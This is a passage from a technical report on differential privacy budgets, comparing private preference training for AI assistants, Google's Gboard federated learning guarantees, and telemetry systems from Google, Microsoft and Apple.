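| Reddit summaries | 11.6% | 62.0% | 64.5% | 68.5% | 72.2% |

These are the clearest figures on how much privacy reduces alignment quality, because each method is reported with and without noise. At ε = 2, ordinary noisy gradients kept about 95% of the improvement on HH-RLHF and the summaries, but only two thirds on OpenAssistant, which has about 14,000 records. However, much of the improvement comes from learning to imitate example answers, and preferences are harder to learn under noise.

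Most of private synthetic data's advantage over real data used without privacy comes from the language model that writes the answers. On HH-RLHF, Pythia already won 55.2% of comparisons after imitating the chosen synthetic answers, and DPO added only 1.3 percentage points. In another test, with Llama-3-8B as the assistant and ε = 4, synthetic data gave a win rate of 60% when a Qwen model wrote the answers and 42% when a Llama model did, compared with 46% for real feedback. The paper reports that DPPrefSyn still won when both methods used the same prompts or the same answer generator, so the private preferences evidently contribute something too.

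Training on synthetic feedback also protected better against attack. In a membership test on Qwen-3-4B, noisy training on real feedback at ε = 4 gave an AUROC of 0.70, only slightly below the 0.74 without privacy protection. Training on synthetic feedback gave 0.51, close to random guessing.

### What the company can reuse

PrivDPO's ε covers only a verdict and Cho and Sun's covers a whole record, so their scores aren't comparable even at equal ε. None of the guarantees in these experiments covers all of one user's data. The δ values also differ. Cho and Sun use 10⁻⁵, while DPPrefSyn and Wu, Inan and colleagues set δ to one divided by the number of records, which is too large for a serious privacy guarantee.

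The methods also differ in what happens when the company wants a second model from the same feedback.

| What the company makes from the feedback | What ε protects | Privacy cost of training another assistant from it |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly reversed verdicts | One verdict | None |
| An assistant trained with PrivDPO | One verdict | ε for each new pass |
| An assistant trained with noisy gradients | One record | The full cost again |
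| A private reward model | One record | None |
| Synthetic preference records | One record | None |

With a small change, PrivDPO could also make repeated passes over the data without further privacy loss. Its two possible values depend only on the text and the current model, so the random draw only decides whether to reverse the verdict. If the company saved the outcome for each record and reused it in every pass, the later passes would be post-processing. But they would repeat the same errors, whereas errors from fresh draws partly average out.

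Reusing a reward model helps most when a company releases new assistants much more often than it needs new preferences. Suppose it trains a private reward model every three months on that quarter's feedback, with a cap on each person's total contribution and ρ = 0.01 each time. Someone who leaves feedback all year has a total ρ of 0.04, or ε ≈ 2.0 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, even if the company releases a new assistant every five hours. If every release added 0.01 to ρ instead, ε would reach 58. The lower figure holds only if the releases use public prompts and no other user data, such as ratings from live tests.

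The saving ends when the company wants fresh feedback. An old reward model was not trained on the kind of answers a newer assistant writes, so it scores them less reliably. Wu, Thareja and colleagues cite this mismatch as the reason for learning online, from judgments of the current model's answers.

### Learning online from private verdicts

The online algorithm of Wu, Thareja and colleagues comes closest to an assistant that never stops learning. In each round:

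1. A prompt arrives, and the system writes one answer with its best current policy and another with a policy that favours answers whose quality is still uncertain.
2. The user picks one, and their device reverses the verdict with probability 1 − α.
3. The system refits the reward model to all the reported verdicts so far and updates both policies.

Regret measures the total shortfall from the best possible assistant over all T rounds. The team proves that regret grows only in proportion to log T, apart from terms that depend on the range and complexity of the possible reward functions. Going from a thousand rounds to ten thousand therefore adds about as much regret as going from ten thousand to a hundred thousand.

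Privacy multiplies this bound by 1/(2α − 1)². The paper's summary simplifies the factor to 1/(e^ε − 1)², which grows at the right rate for small ε but is misleading for larger values.

| ε | Shortened factor 1/(e^ε − 1)² | Exact factor ((e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1))² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 16.7 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 0.0027 | 1.2 |

The exact factor never falls below 1. At ε = 0.5, the system needs roughly 17 times as many verdicts to learn as much as it would without noise, while at ε = 3 it needs only about 22% more. The shortened factor, read literally, would mean that adding noise at ε = 3 cuts regret by more than 99%.

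In this design, the device randomises each verdict once, so the company can reuse it in every later round of retraining without raising the verdict's ε. A person's total ε still grows with every new verdict they give. Someone who gives one a week at ε = 0.5 reaches a total of 26 after a year, if all the verdicts reveal the same opinion. The design does not protect the prompts.

The result is a proof about what is possible, but nobody can run the algorithm at a useful scale. Measuring the uncertainty in step 1 requires searching through all plausible reward functions, which is intractable for a language model. The team therefore tested only the offline version, and they leave open the problem of finding a practical algorithm with the same guarantee.

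### Paying for every answer

*Privacy Without Regret* adds the noise after training, when a reward model's scores determine which answer the user sees. This protects the preferences used to train the reward model, even though the company trained it without privacy. The simpler of the paper's two methods, PrivBoN, generates several answers, adds noise to each answer's score and returns the answer with the highest noisy score.

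The noise can even improve the choice, because with thousands of candidates, the top score often goes to an answer that the reward model overrates. In tests on school mathematics problems with 4,096 candidates, picking the answer that one weak reward model scored highest lowered accuracy by 1.9% compared with generating a single answer, while PrivBoN raised it by 1.2%. The paper calculates a level of ε, about 0.8 in its example, above which privacy does not reduce quality, because good selection already requires at least as much noise as privacy does.

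But that is 0.8 for each answer. Under basic composition, a total budget of ε = 50 would last for only about 60 answers, and 50 is already far too high to protect anyone. The second method, PrivITP, stretches the budget:

1. Generate a set of answers and use their scores to calculate a threshold, with noise.
2. Generate a fresh set and go through it one answer at a time. Add noise to each score and accept answers above the threshold with a probability that rises with the score.
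3. Return the first accepted answer, and charge the budget according to how many answers came before it.

Most searches end early and use much less of the privacy budget than the worst case. With a total ε of 50 and up to 16 candidates, PrivITP answered about three times as many questions as it would have if every search had been counted as the worst case. A busy assistant would still use up that budget almost immediately.

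A privately trained reward model doesn't have this problem. Adding noise at selection also requires a known limit on how much one record can change any score, and nobody has a useful limit for large neural networks. For a service with millions of users, it makes more sense to protect privacy during training and use noise at selection to avoid overrated answers.

### Rare and minority feedback

Clipping affects surprising feedback most. In DPO, a record's gradient grows with ψ, so a verdict to which the model assigned 10% probability (ψ = 0.9) has a gradient nine times as large as one to which it assigned 90%, if the texts are otherwise comparable. A low clipping cap makes the two gradients equal in size. If the model has mostly learned from the majority, people with different preferences lose the extra influence that ordinary training would have given them. Cho and Sun's reward model avoids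 this because its cap never takes effect, and PrivDPO doesn't clip at all.

Noise, by contrast, hides groups according to their absolute size, not their share of users. If m people's clipped gradients point the same way, they move the sum by up to mC, while the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of zC. With the noise multiplier z at 7.1, three people are too few to detect, but a thousand stand out clearly even if they make up only 0.1% of a million users. A large service can therefore learn from small minorities that a small service would miss.

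Random reversal also hurts small groups most. Suppose 70 of 100 people in a group prefer a certain kind of answer, a margin of 40 votes. At ε = 1, the corrected margin has a standard deviation of about 19 votes, so the preference is still visible. In a group of 20 with the same 70% preference, the margin is 8 votes and the standard deviation is about 9, so the noise can hide the preference.

Cho and Sun's theory confirms that some of this loss is unavoidable. To prove a limit on how well any private method can do, they compare two possible worlds that differ only in which answer is best in one rare situation. For an assistant, that might be a question that only patients with an uncommon disease ask. A non-private method could tell the two worlds apart from a few records of that situation, but no private method can react strongly to so few records.

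DPPrefSyn offers some evidence that private training can preserve different tastes. On OpenAssistant at ε = 4, three clusters gave better results than one, and five or eight did about as well as three. Each cluster labels a share of the synthetic pairs proportional to its size, so a preference shared by a tenth of the records can shape a tenth of the new data. When the researchers used PPO instead of DPO, they averaged the scores of all the clusters' reward models, which gave small clusters more weight than their size alone would.

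DPPrefSyn discards clusters with too few records because its privacy calculation needs a minimum size, so the smallest groups may drop out entirely. The clusters group similar choices, which don't necessarily correspond to groups of people. The reported improvement is an average over all test questions, so it doesn't show whether people with unusual preferences got better answers. An operator could check this by measuring quality separately for each group, but those measurements would also use private feedback, and the noise added for privacy would be largest relative to the results for the smallest groups.

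## What budgets has keyboard learning achieved?

Since 2022, Google has trained the language models in Gboard, its keyboard for Android phones, under privacy guarantees that cover all of the training data on a device. This is a stronger unit of privacy than the experiments on preference training use. Gboard is also a deployed system, and Google has replaced some of its models several times.

### Training on phones

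Gboard's language models suggest the next word, complete phrases and re-rank the candidates for a word while someone is typing it, which Google calls rescoring. Google trains them by federated learning, so the phones compute the updates and the typed text stays where it is. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe how they trained more than twenty such models, with 2.4 to 6.4 million weights each. A typical round works like this:

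1. Phones that are charging and on an unmetered network check in with the server and download the current model. The round needs at least 6,500 of them.
2. Each phone trains the model on its own stored typing and clips the resulting change to a fixed length.
3. The server adds up the changes, adds noise from a DP-FTRL tree with a noise multiplier of 7, and updates the model.
4. A timer on each phone keeps it out of training for a set time, which was two to six days in the 2023 runs.

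Clipping applies to a phone's whole update, however much its owner has typed, so the unit of privacy is one device.

Using 6,500 phones per round strengthens privacy but takes more computation. On more than three language tasks, a run with 500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 0.54 was about as accurate as one with 6,500 phones and a multiplier of 7. The average update is equally noisy in both, but ρ falls with the square of the noise multiplier, so each participation adds 168 times less to ρ in the larger run. Larger rounds also use up the population faster. A million phones last for 2,000 rounds at 500 per round but only 153 rounds at 6,500, after which the same phones have to participate again.

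Xu and colleagues also pretrained each model on C4, a public collection of web pages. The models then needed about 1,000 fewer rounds of private training to reach the same accuracy, which means each phone participates fewer times.

### The 2023 models

The next table lists eleven of the next-word models. The change in use is how much more or less often people picked a suggested word than with Gboard's previous model. An n-gram model is an older type of model that counts short sequences of words.

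| Model | Rounds | Estimated devices (millions) | Most rounds per device | ρ | Change in use | Previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, US (second model) | 1,360 | 15 | 2 | 0.25 | −0.30% | Neural, no DP |
| Spanish, Spain | 1,900 | 4.21 | 3 | 0.35 | +0.29% | Neural, ρ = 0.81 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 3,600 | 16.6 | 3 | 0.45 | +0.18% | Neural, no DP |
| English, UK | 980 | 2.38 | 4 | 0.48 | +3.26% | N-gram |
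| German, Germany | 930 | 3.24 | 4 | 0.48 | +8.28% | N-gram |
| Spanish, Spain (second model) | 1,750 | 4.21 | 4 | 0.52 | +0.32% | Neural, ρ = 0.81 |
| Italian, Italy | 1,620 | 3.32 | 5 | 0.71 | +3.98% | N-gram |
| French, France | 1,280 | 2.79 | 5 | 0.89 | +3.78% | N-gram |
| English, India | 1,290 | 7.72 | 6 | 1.14 | +0.19% | Neural, no DP |
| English, US | 2,800 | 13 | 7 | 1.31 | −0.39% | Neural, no DP |
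| Portuguese, Portugal | 530 | 0.83 | 8 | 1.86 | +3.99% | N-gram |

At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the range from ρ = 0.25 to ρ = 1.86 corresponds to ε from 4.49 to 13.69. Portugal has the weakest guarantee even though its training run was the shortest, because with so few phones, the same ones returned after as few as 54 rounds. Even with a large population, ρ depends on how soon phones can return and how many rounds training lasts. Phones could return after two days for the first US model. For the second, they had to wait six days and training ran for half as many rounds, which cut ρ by four fifths.

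The gains over n-gram models mostly reflect neural models' better predictions. Only the American, Brazilian and Indian rows compare a model with DP to a neural model without it, and there the differences are small, under half a percent. But the models with DP were also trained with newer methods, and a model without DP might have done better if trained the same way.

### Spain and Brazil

Spain has the longest record of private keyboard training. In 2020, Google trained a Spanish model with clipping and noise but without a meaningful formal guarantee. The first formal guarantee came in February 2022, when *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) reported a model for Spain with ρ = 0.81, or ε = 8.9. Training took 2,000 rounds over six days, and each phone could take part at most once every 24 hours.

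| Spain's next-word model | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8.9 | First formal guarantee |
| 2023 | 5.37 | Phones wait six days instead of one |
| 2024 | 3.42 | Better noise pattern |

The formula for the tree explains the first improvement fairly well. With 11 levels and a noise multiplier of 7, each participation adds 11/(2 × 49) ≈ 0.11 to the privacy loss. In 2022, a phone's participations were at least 313 rounds apart, so it could participate at most seven times in 2,000 rounds, for a total of about 0.79. In 2023 the limit was three participations, for a total of about 0.34. Both totals are slightly below the published figures because a phone's separate participations share the largest nodes of the tree.

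*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that, for the second improvement, Google replaced the tree with a matrix factorisation and kept the number of phones per round the same. It also announces the first Gboard models with ε below 1. The Portuguese model for Brazil reached ε = 0.994. It trained for 2,000 rounds over 14 days with more than 12,000 phones in each round, and no phone took part more than twice.

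Results from McMahan and colleagues show why the Brazilian model needed such large rounds. With 6,500 phones per round, 2,000 rounds need 13 million participations, so none of Brazil's 16.6 million phones had to take part more than once, and ε was about 1.25. With 12,000 phones per round, some had to take part twice, but the noise multiplier could rise from 8.7 to 16.1 without making the average update noisier. The added noise lowered ε by more than the second participation raised it, for a net ε of 0.98. In Spain, 12,000 phones per round would mean almost six participations per phone. Google obtained another model with ε = 0.994 by pooling Spanish speakers from several Latin American countries, and launched it in five of them.

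### What one training run leaves out

Xu and colleagues are unusually clear about what their guarantee covers. It applies to one training run and to every intermediate model in that run, including those the server sends to participating phones. It does not cover the choice of training settings or of which checkpoint to launch, although both can depend on users' data.

Tuning could cause more privacy loss than the final run. Xu and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the clipping cap in small runs with 500 phones per round. If such a run used the noise multiplier of 0.54 from the earlier comparison and lasted 1,000 rounds, the privacy loss for a phone that took part once would be ρ ≈ 17, or ε ≈ 57. The participating phones receive the models from these runs, but the public sees only the settings chosen with their help. The best settings were much the same for every language, so Xu and colleagues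 concluded that tuning seems unnecessary. A company could avoid this privacy loss by tuning once on public data.

The guarantee is also per device. Someone who types on both a phone and a tablet may contribute twice to every round, which raises ρ fourfold in the worst case. Spain's ρ of 0.35 would then become 1.4, or ε ≈ 13.

Finally, each published number covers a single model, while a phone may help to train many. The following total is a worst-case calculation from the published figures, not one that Google reports. Suppose a phone in Spain took part as often as allowed in the 2022 next-word model, the first 2023 next-word model and the 2023 rescoring model:

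$$\rho=0.81+0.35+0.89=2.05,\qquad \varepsilon\le 2.05+2\sqrt{2.05\times 23.03}\approx 16.$$

The tighter conversion that Google uses would give ε ≈ 14.5. Phrase completion adds no privacy loss, because it only post-processes the output of the next-word model. But Spain had a second next-word model in 2023 (ρ = 0.52), another in 2024 (ρ ≈ 0.16, inferred from its ε) and a new rescoring model in 2025 (ρ = 0.20). A phone that contributed fully to all six models would reach ρ ≈ 2.9, or ε ≈ 19. McMahan and Thakurta had pointed out that their ρ of 0.81 was a stronger guarantee than the 2.63 chosen for the 2020 US census, but the total of 2.9 is weaker than the census figure.

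Few phones can have come close to this total, because a phone would have had to be available at the right times in every run and send updates that always reached the clipping cap. The total also covers everything on the phone over several years, whereas a message on the phone only during the 2022 run incurs at most 0.81. Still, somebody who asks how much Gboard could have revealed about them needs the sum, not the separate figures for Spain, which are all below 10.

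### Synthetic text and trusted hardware

By May 2025, according to McMahan and colleagues, Google had replaced all of Gboard's older federated language models with models trained under DP. The new rescoring model for Spain had ε = 4, compared with 9.01 for its predecessor. Brazil's had ε = 1.234 and Indonesia's 2.74, while Mexico's was still at 11.58. Indonesia's vocabulary came from a separate analytics system for discovering words, whose privacy loss must be accounted for separately.

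Better public data reduces how much a model has to learn from private typing. In *Synthetic and federated*, Xu and Zhang (2025) asked large language models to pick out web text that people might discuss on their phones, rewrite articles as chats, and invent messages to family members. Before private training, a model pretrained on this text was 22.8% more accurate, in relative terms, than one pretrained on ordinary web pages. After private training, the advantage was slight. Synthetic text thus reduces the rounds of private training needed more than it improves the final model. Training on real typing remained critical for the models Google launched.

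The same post describes how small private models can help a large one. Google's proofreading feature uses a large language model that is too big to train on phones. The engineers instead trained small models on phones with DP, used them to judge which synthetic examples looked most like real typing, and gave those examples more weight when training the large model. The small models' scores are post-processing, so using them adds no privacy loss. However, the engineers also fitted the weighting to results from the live product, and a complete account would have to include those results if they came from users' private data.

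Until recently, all these guarantees depended on Google's server adding the noise correctly. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes access controls that kept phones' individual updates from engineers, and a cryptographic method called secure aggregation that can hide them from the server too. Neither lets an outsider check that the noise was added correctly. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) proposed moving the server's work into trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a server that keep data secret from its operator and can prove which program they are running.

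Google now uses such a system for Gboard. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (September 2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe the steps:

1. A phone checks a public log that lists the programs allowed to use its data.
2. It encrypts its training data and uploads it. Only those programs, running in the protected hardware, can obtain the key, which expires after a set time.
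3. Once enough phones have uploaded, the program plans who takes part in which round and trains the model with noise.
4. The program releases only results that meet its privacy rules. The published example stops if ρ would exceed 0.58.

Planning the rounds in advance improves privacy. For an English model with 5,000 rounds, the old system let one phone take part up to eight times, sometimes only 561 rounds apart. The new system spread 11.8 million uploads evenly, so no phone took part more than three times, and its turns were at least 1,822 rounds apart. It needed a noise multiplier of 5.16 instead of 9.54 to reach ρ = 0.232. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, a model with ρ = 0.215 performed as well as the production model, whose comparable ρ was 0.641. That lowers ε from 8.3 to 4.7 by the simple conversion. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

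The new system also reached more people. Over 38 days, the old system used only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones available for a Japanese model, favouring phones that were available often or when few others were. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all.

In exchange, the typed text now leaves the phone in encrypted form, and its secrecy depends on hardware with known weaknesses. The operator can also see which encrypted uploads each round uses. Daly and colleagues suggest hiding this, which would allow them to claim amplification by sampling. The limit in their example applies to one program, so a phone that supplies data to several programs still needs a total across them. The public log should make that total much easier for outsiders to calculate.

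### Is an ε of 10 reasonable?

Google judges its budgets by the tiers in *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a guide for practitioners. The tiers apply to guarantees that cover all of a user's data.

| ε | Rating in the guide |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 | Strong |
| Above 1, up to 10 | Reasonable |
| Above 10 | Weak or no formal guarantee |

By this standard, most of the 2023 models were reasonable, but the India and Portugal models and the first US model were not. The phone in Spain contributed only to models in the middle tier, but its worst-case total falls in the lowest tier.

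The guide calls ε ≤ 10 a "currently undocumented but still widely used goal". Its main practical argument is that complex models remain useful at about ε = 10. That is a reason companies choose 10, but it doesn't show whether 10 protects anyone. The guide itself notes that ε = 10 allows one person's data to make an outcome 22,026 times more likely. The guide is also not an independent standard for Gboard, because Xu, McMahan and Thakurta co-wrote it.

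Critics want smaller budgets. *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (2022) cites Dwork's recommendation of ε ≤ 1 and objects to the high budgets common in practice. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) criticises organisations for calling data "DP-protected" at ε values that sometimes exceed 50, without testing how much protection remains. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), which applies the same tiers to synthetic data, is more tolerant but still calls a guarantee with ε above 10 vacuous on its own.

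The best defence of large ε values is that real attacks usually achieve much less than ε permits. *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (2023) tested this on a next-word model with 4.1 million weights, similar to Gboard's. The researchers trained it on Stack Overflow posts from 341,000 users and added 1,000 artificial users, each of which always submitted an update in its own random direction. They then estimated ε from how far the model had moved in those directions.

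| Formal ε | Estimate from the final model | Estimate from all updates |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.57 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 89 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 382 |
| None (clipping without noise) | 4.6 | 45,800 |

Someone who sees only the final model apparently learns very little, even when the formal ε is 300. Someone who sees every update can learn nearly as much as the formal ε allows, except at the highest noise level. The estimates are not proven limits, as the 382 in the third row shows. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) treats a low audit result as necessary but often not sufficient for calling a model private.

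The first column of estimates is more relevant for a keyboard, because the public receives only the finished model. An attacker would need to control many phones to collect the intermediate versions. An assistant that releases every version gives everyone the intermediate ones, so its operator has much less reason to hope that the real leakage is far below ε. An ε of 10 is therefore easier to defend for Gboard than for such an assistant.

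### From a keyboard to an assistant

The largest models that Daly and colleagues trained had 10 million weights, about 1/700 of Mistral-7B's. Google has pretrained a model with about a billion weights, VaultGemma-1B, from scratch with DP, so size alone does not rule out DP. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) includes tests of that model. But pretraining on stored text is easier to organise than learning from phones that are only sometimes available. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) predicts that trusted hardware will make larger language models possible in federated learning too. Daly and colleagues say that much larger models may need graphics processors inside the trusted hardware and faster communication between machines.

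The difference in data may matter more. Spain's 2023 model used at least 12 million participations to train a few million weights. Each phone contributed ordinary typing, in which every next word is a correct answer to learn from, and speakers of a language mostly agree on those answers. People rate an assistant's responses much less often, the questions vary widely, and raters may disagree. An operator could compensate by training a small reward model, or a small model that selects synthetic text, like Google's.

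The keyboard run for Spain took 1,900 rounds, slightly more than an assistant updated every five hours would complete in a year. With the same noise, one training step per round and 6,500 users in each round, the assistant could release every version for a year at the same ρ of 0.35 per user. But each user could take part only three times, almost 110 days apart, and the next year would add another 0.35 to ρ.

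## What do telemetry systems show about budgets that renew every day?

Gboard uses private data in occasional training runs. Telemetry, the usage data that software sends to its maker, arrives every day for years, much like ratings of an assistant. Google, Microsoft and Apple have all collected telemetry with local DP, which adds noise on users' devices. This makes it easy to guarantee privacy for one report or one day, but the same people report again the next day, and the three companies handled this differently.

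### One noisy thumbs-up

Suppose 10,000 people rate a new version of an assistant and 80% of them give a thumbs-up. With randomised response at ε = 1, where 73.1% of reports are truthful on average, the company can expect about 63.9% of the reports to be thumbs-up, because 0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.269 = 0.639. It then corrects the reported share y to estimate the true approval rate a:

$$\hat a=\frac{y-(1-p)}{2p-1},\qquad p=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

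Here p is the probability that a report is truthful, and y = 0.639 gives an estimate of 80%. In practice the estimate varies because the number of false reports varies. For n users, the standard deviation from this variation is $e^{\varepsilon/2}/\big((e^{\varepsilon}-1)\sqrt n\big)$.

| ε | Chance of a truthful report | Standard deviation, 10,000 users | Standard deviation, 1 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
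| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10 percentage points | 1.0 points |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 2.0 points | 0.20 points |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.96 points | 0.096 points |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.14 points | 0.014 points |

At ε = 1, 10,000 users are enough to measure an overall approval rate, but not to detect a rare problem. If 0.5% of users report that an answer was dangerous, that is 50 people, and the noise in the count has a standard deviation of 96. Among a million users, there would be 5,000 such reports and a standard deviation of 960, so the problem would be detectable. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) calculates how many reports are needed to detect one answer among many at ε ≈ 1.1. An answer given by 1% of people requires a million reports, one given by 0.1% requires 100 million, and one given by 0.01% requires 10 billion.

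Asking a user the same question repeatedly weakens their privacy, because the fresh noise in each answer averages out. Erlingsson and colleagues consider someone who answers the same question 100 times, truthfully 75% of the time. If 75 of the reports are "yes", the odds against a true answer of "no" are about 7 × 10²³ to 1. The company could instead spread a total ε of 1 over a year of daily reports, but each report would then be almost random, and the estimated daily approval rate from a million users would have a standard deviation of 37 percentage points.

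### Chrome remembers its noise

Google's answer to this problem was RAPPOR, which collected settings from Chrome users who had agreed to share usage statistics. It adds noise twice. For a yes-or-no question, with the parameters Google used in Chrome, it works like this:

1. The device draws a noisy answer once, which matches the true answer with a probability of 62.5%, and stores it.
2. For every report, it sends "yes" with a probability of 75% if the stored answer is "yes", and 50% if the stored answer is "no".

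Someone who collects the reports for years can work out the stored answer, but not the true one. If they were undecided at the start, they never become more than 62.5% sure of the true answer. Engineers call reusing a stored response memoisation. The second step makes devices harder to track, since a device that kept sending the same long series of stored answers would be easy to recognise.

Google wanted to know which homepages malicious software was setting in people's browsers. Chrome turned each homepage address into a pattern of 128 bits, with at most two set to 1, and then randomised every bit. A single report had ε = 0.53. By Erlingsson and colleagues' formula, all the reports about one homepage together have ε ≈ 2.04, however long the collection lasts. About 14 million people reported each day, and Google found 31 unexpected homepages, though it could detect a homepage only if more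 than about 14,000 of those people used it.

The limit of 2.04 applies to each homepage separately. When someone changes their homepage, Chrome draws a new noisy pattern, which can add another 2.04. With enough reports, an observer can also see when the old pattern stopped. Memoisation fails completely if the true answer changes constantly and predictably. Erlingsson and colleagues give the example of asking people their age in days every day. Each answer gets its own noise, but any one true answer determines the rest, so the company could eventually work out the age. They suggest stopping after a certain number of reports or adding more noise each time.

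Ratings of an assistant are more like this case than the homepage case. Each rating is of a new answer, so there is no stored response to reuse, but many of one person's ratings may express the same opinion.

RAPPOR is no longer in favour at Google. Desfontaines, in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, describes it as deprecated.

### Windows rounds before it remembers

Microsoft wanted to know how many seconds people spend in each app. This number changes a little almost every time, so a device with a stored answer for every possible number would draw new noise at almost every report. Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin (2017), in *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately*, solve this by rounding first. In the simplest version, with a report every six hours:

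1. The device picks a secret random threshold between zero and six hours and keeps it.
2. It draws and stores one noisy bit for "zero hours" and another for "six hours". At ε = 1, the first is a one with a probability of 27%, the second with a probability of 73%.
3. For each report, it rounds the time spent in the app down to zero or up to six hours, depending on the threshold, and takes the stored bit for that value.
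4. It flips this bit with a probability of 20% and sends it.

Rounding 40 minutes to either zero or six hours preserves the average across many devices, because each device has its own threshold and about one in nine rounds up to six hours. By Ding and colleagues' error bound, the estimated average for a million devices is within about 1.8 minutes of the true average with 95% probability. For 10,000 devices, the margin is about 18 minutes.

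If someone uses an app for 40 minutes in one period and 45 in the next, the two times almost always round to the same value, so the device sends the same stored bit. As long as the rounded value doesn't change, ε stays at 1, however many reports the device sends. In a test on 31 days of data from 3 million users, more than 2 million kept the same rounded value for each of two apps.

If someone suddenly starts using an app for hours, the stored bit may switch. The company then learns that something changed, but not how much the person used the app before or after. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that memoisation violates differential privacy because the company can distinguish a person whose habits keep changing from one whose habits never do. Their guarantee covers only people whose rounded values change at the same times. In the test, between 1% and 5% of users shared their pattern of changes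 with at most one other person.

The random flips in step 4 only slightly blur the time of a change. Moving a change by one report alters the probability of what the company sees by a factor of at most four, but moving it by ten reports, or two and a half days, can alter that probability by a factor of a million.

Microsoft deployed the method in Windows 10 with a published ε of 0.686 for one app over one six-hour period. For all apps together, ε is only 1.672, because the total time spent in them cannot exceed six hours. With the published settings, Ding and colleagues' formulas give 0.57 and 1.34, so the published figures are conservative. If devices generated new noise for every report, the 1,460 reports in a year could add up to an ε of more than 2,400. Memoisation prevents this for people with steady habits, but no published figure covers a year of reports from someone whose habits change.

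### Apple's daily allowance

Apple's devices add fresh noise to each event, such as typing an emoji, rather than storing noisy answers, and they limit how many events they send per day. Apple published neither ε nor the limits when it announced the system in 2016. In *Privacy Loss in Apple’s Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017), Tang, Korolova and colleagues found both by decompiling the software, tracing it while it ran and changing its configuration files.

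| Data | ε per item | Items allowed per day | ε per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All four | | | 16 |

The feature for links into apps did not yet work on Macs, so the actual maximum privacy loss there was 6 per day. On iPhones with iOS 10.1.1, the maximum was 14 per day because those phones could send only one new word per day.

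Even the daily limits were not strict, because unused allowance carried over. Tang and colleagues describe someone who types no emoji for 20 days and then types two in each of ten languages. The device would send ten of them that day and ten the next, for an ε of 10 per day instead of 1. Nothing limited the total over the life of a device, so a year at the full daily allowance of ε = 16 could reach an ε of 5,840. Better accounting hardly helps, because each report already has a fairly large ε. Reporting one emoji a day for a year gives a total ε of 365 if the ε values are added, or about 312 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ if the ρ values are added and converted to ε.

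The daily allowance could also grow without anyone outside Apple noticing. Tang and colleagues found that it had risen by at least 29 in a test version of iOS 11.

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, called an ε of 14 per day "relatively pointless", according to 9to5Mac. In Wired, he gave the example of a phone that reports every day whether its owner has a one-in-a-million disease. After one upload at ε = 14, the company could be about 50% sure that the person had the disease, and after two it would be practically certain. The arithmetic is right, since e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million, which roughly cancels the initial one-in-a-million odds. His example is a worst case, though, because it uses the whole day's budget on a single question.

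Wired reported that Apple "strongly disputes the research", but Apple's own documents make a better case for the system. According to Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* (2017), the reports contain no device identifiers, and a server discards IP addresses and any links between reports when they arrive. Without knowing which reports came from the same phone, nobody can average out one person's noise. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* lists an ε and a daily limit for each feature. In the iOS 11 version, the total ε is at most 38 per day for someone who uses every feature. The values in Desfontaines' more recent list add up to 54.

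Removing identifiers protects users, but only if Apple does what it promises, and local DP is meant to work without users having to trust the company. Local noise alone gives little protection at these settings. At ε = 4, the single bit that Safari sends about a website that drains the battery is false only 1.8% of the time, although many websites can produce the same bit. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, welcomed the removal of identifiers but pointed out that the privacy loss measured by ε still has no limit in the long run.

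With Apple's method, a report that reflects a change in someone's habits uses no more of the privacy budget than one that repeats yesterday's, and there is no stored answer whose switch would reveal the change. But people with steady habits get no benefit from them. If someone could link the reports, a person who sends the same emoji every day would be the easiest to expose.

### Finding new words in Gboard

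Google's keyboard needs to learn words that are missing from its dictionary. *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that builds these words letter by letter. If "CO" is already a common beginning, a phone whose owner has typed "COVID-19" sends a vote for "COV" with noise added. The server keeps the most popular beginnings and collects votes on the next letter from a new group of 500,000 phones. After 15 letters, it repeats the process with other phones to find words it missed. The search for English words in the US involved 15 million people, each of whom voted on only one letter position.

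The noise added on the phone gives ε = 10 for each word. In tests with known words, a higher ε improved the results only a little, which is probably why the team chose 10. Once the server has added up the votes and deleted the individual records, the noise in everyone else's votes also helps mask each vote. This lowers ε to 0.315 per word, at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Desfontaines notes that the same effect would presumably lower the figures for Apple's system.

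A phone may contribute up to 60 words, collected over 60 days. The noise added on the phone allows an ε of up to 600 for all 60 words together. The published figure for the summed votes implies an ε of about 19 with a δ of about 4%, which is not a useful guarantee for a person. A direct analysis might give a better result, but Sun and colleagues leave a guarantee for whole users to future work.

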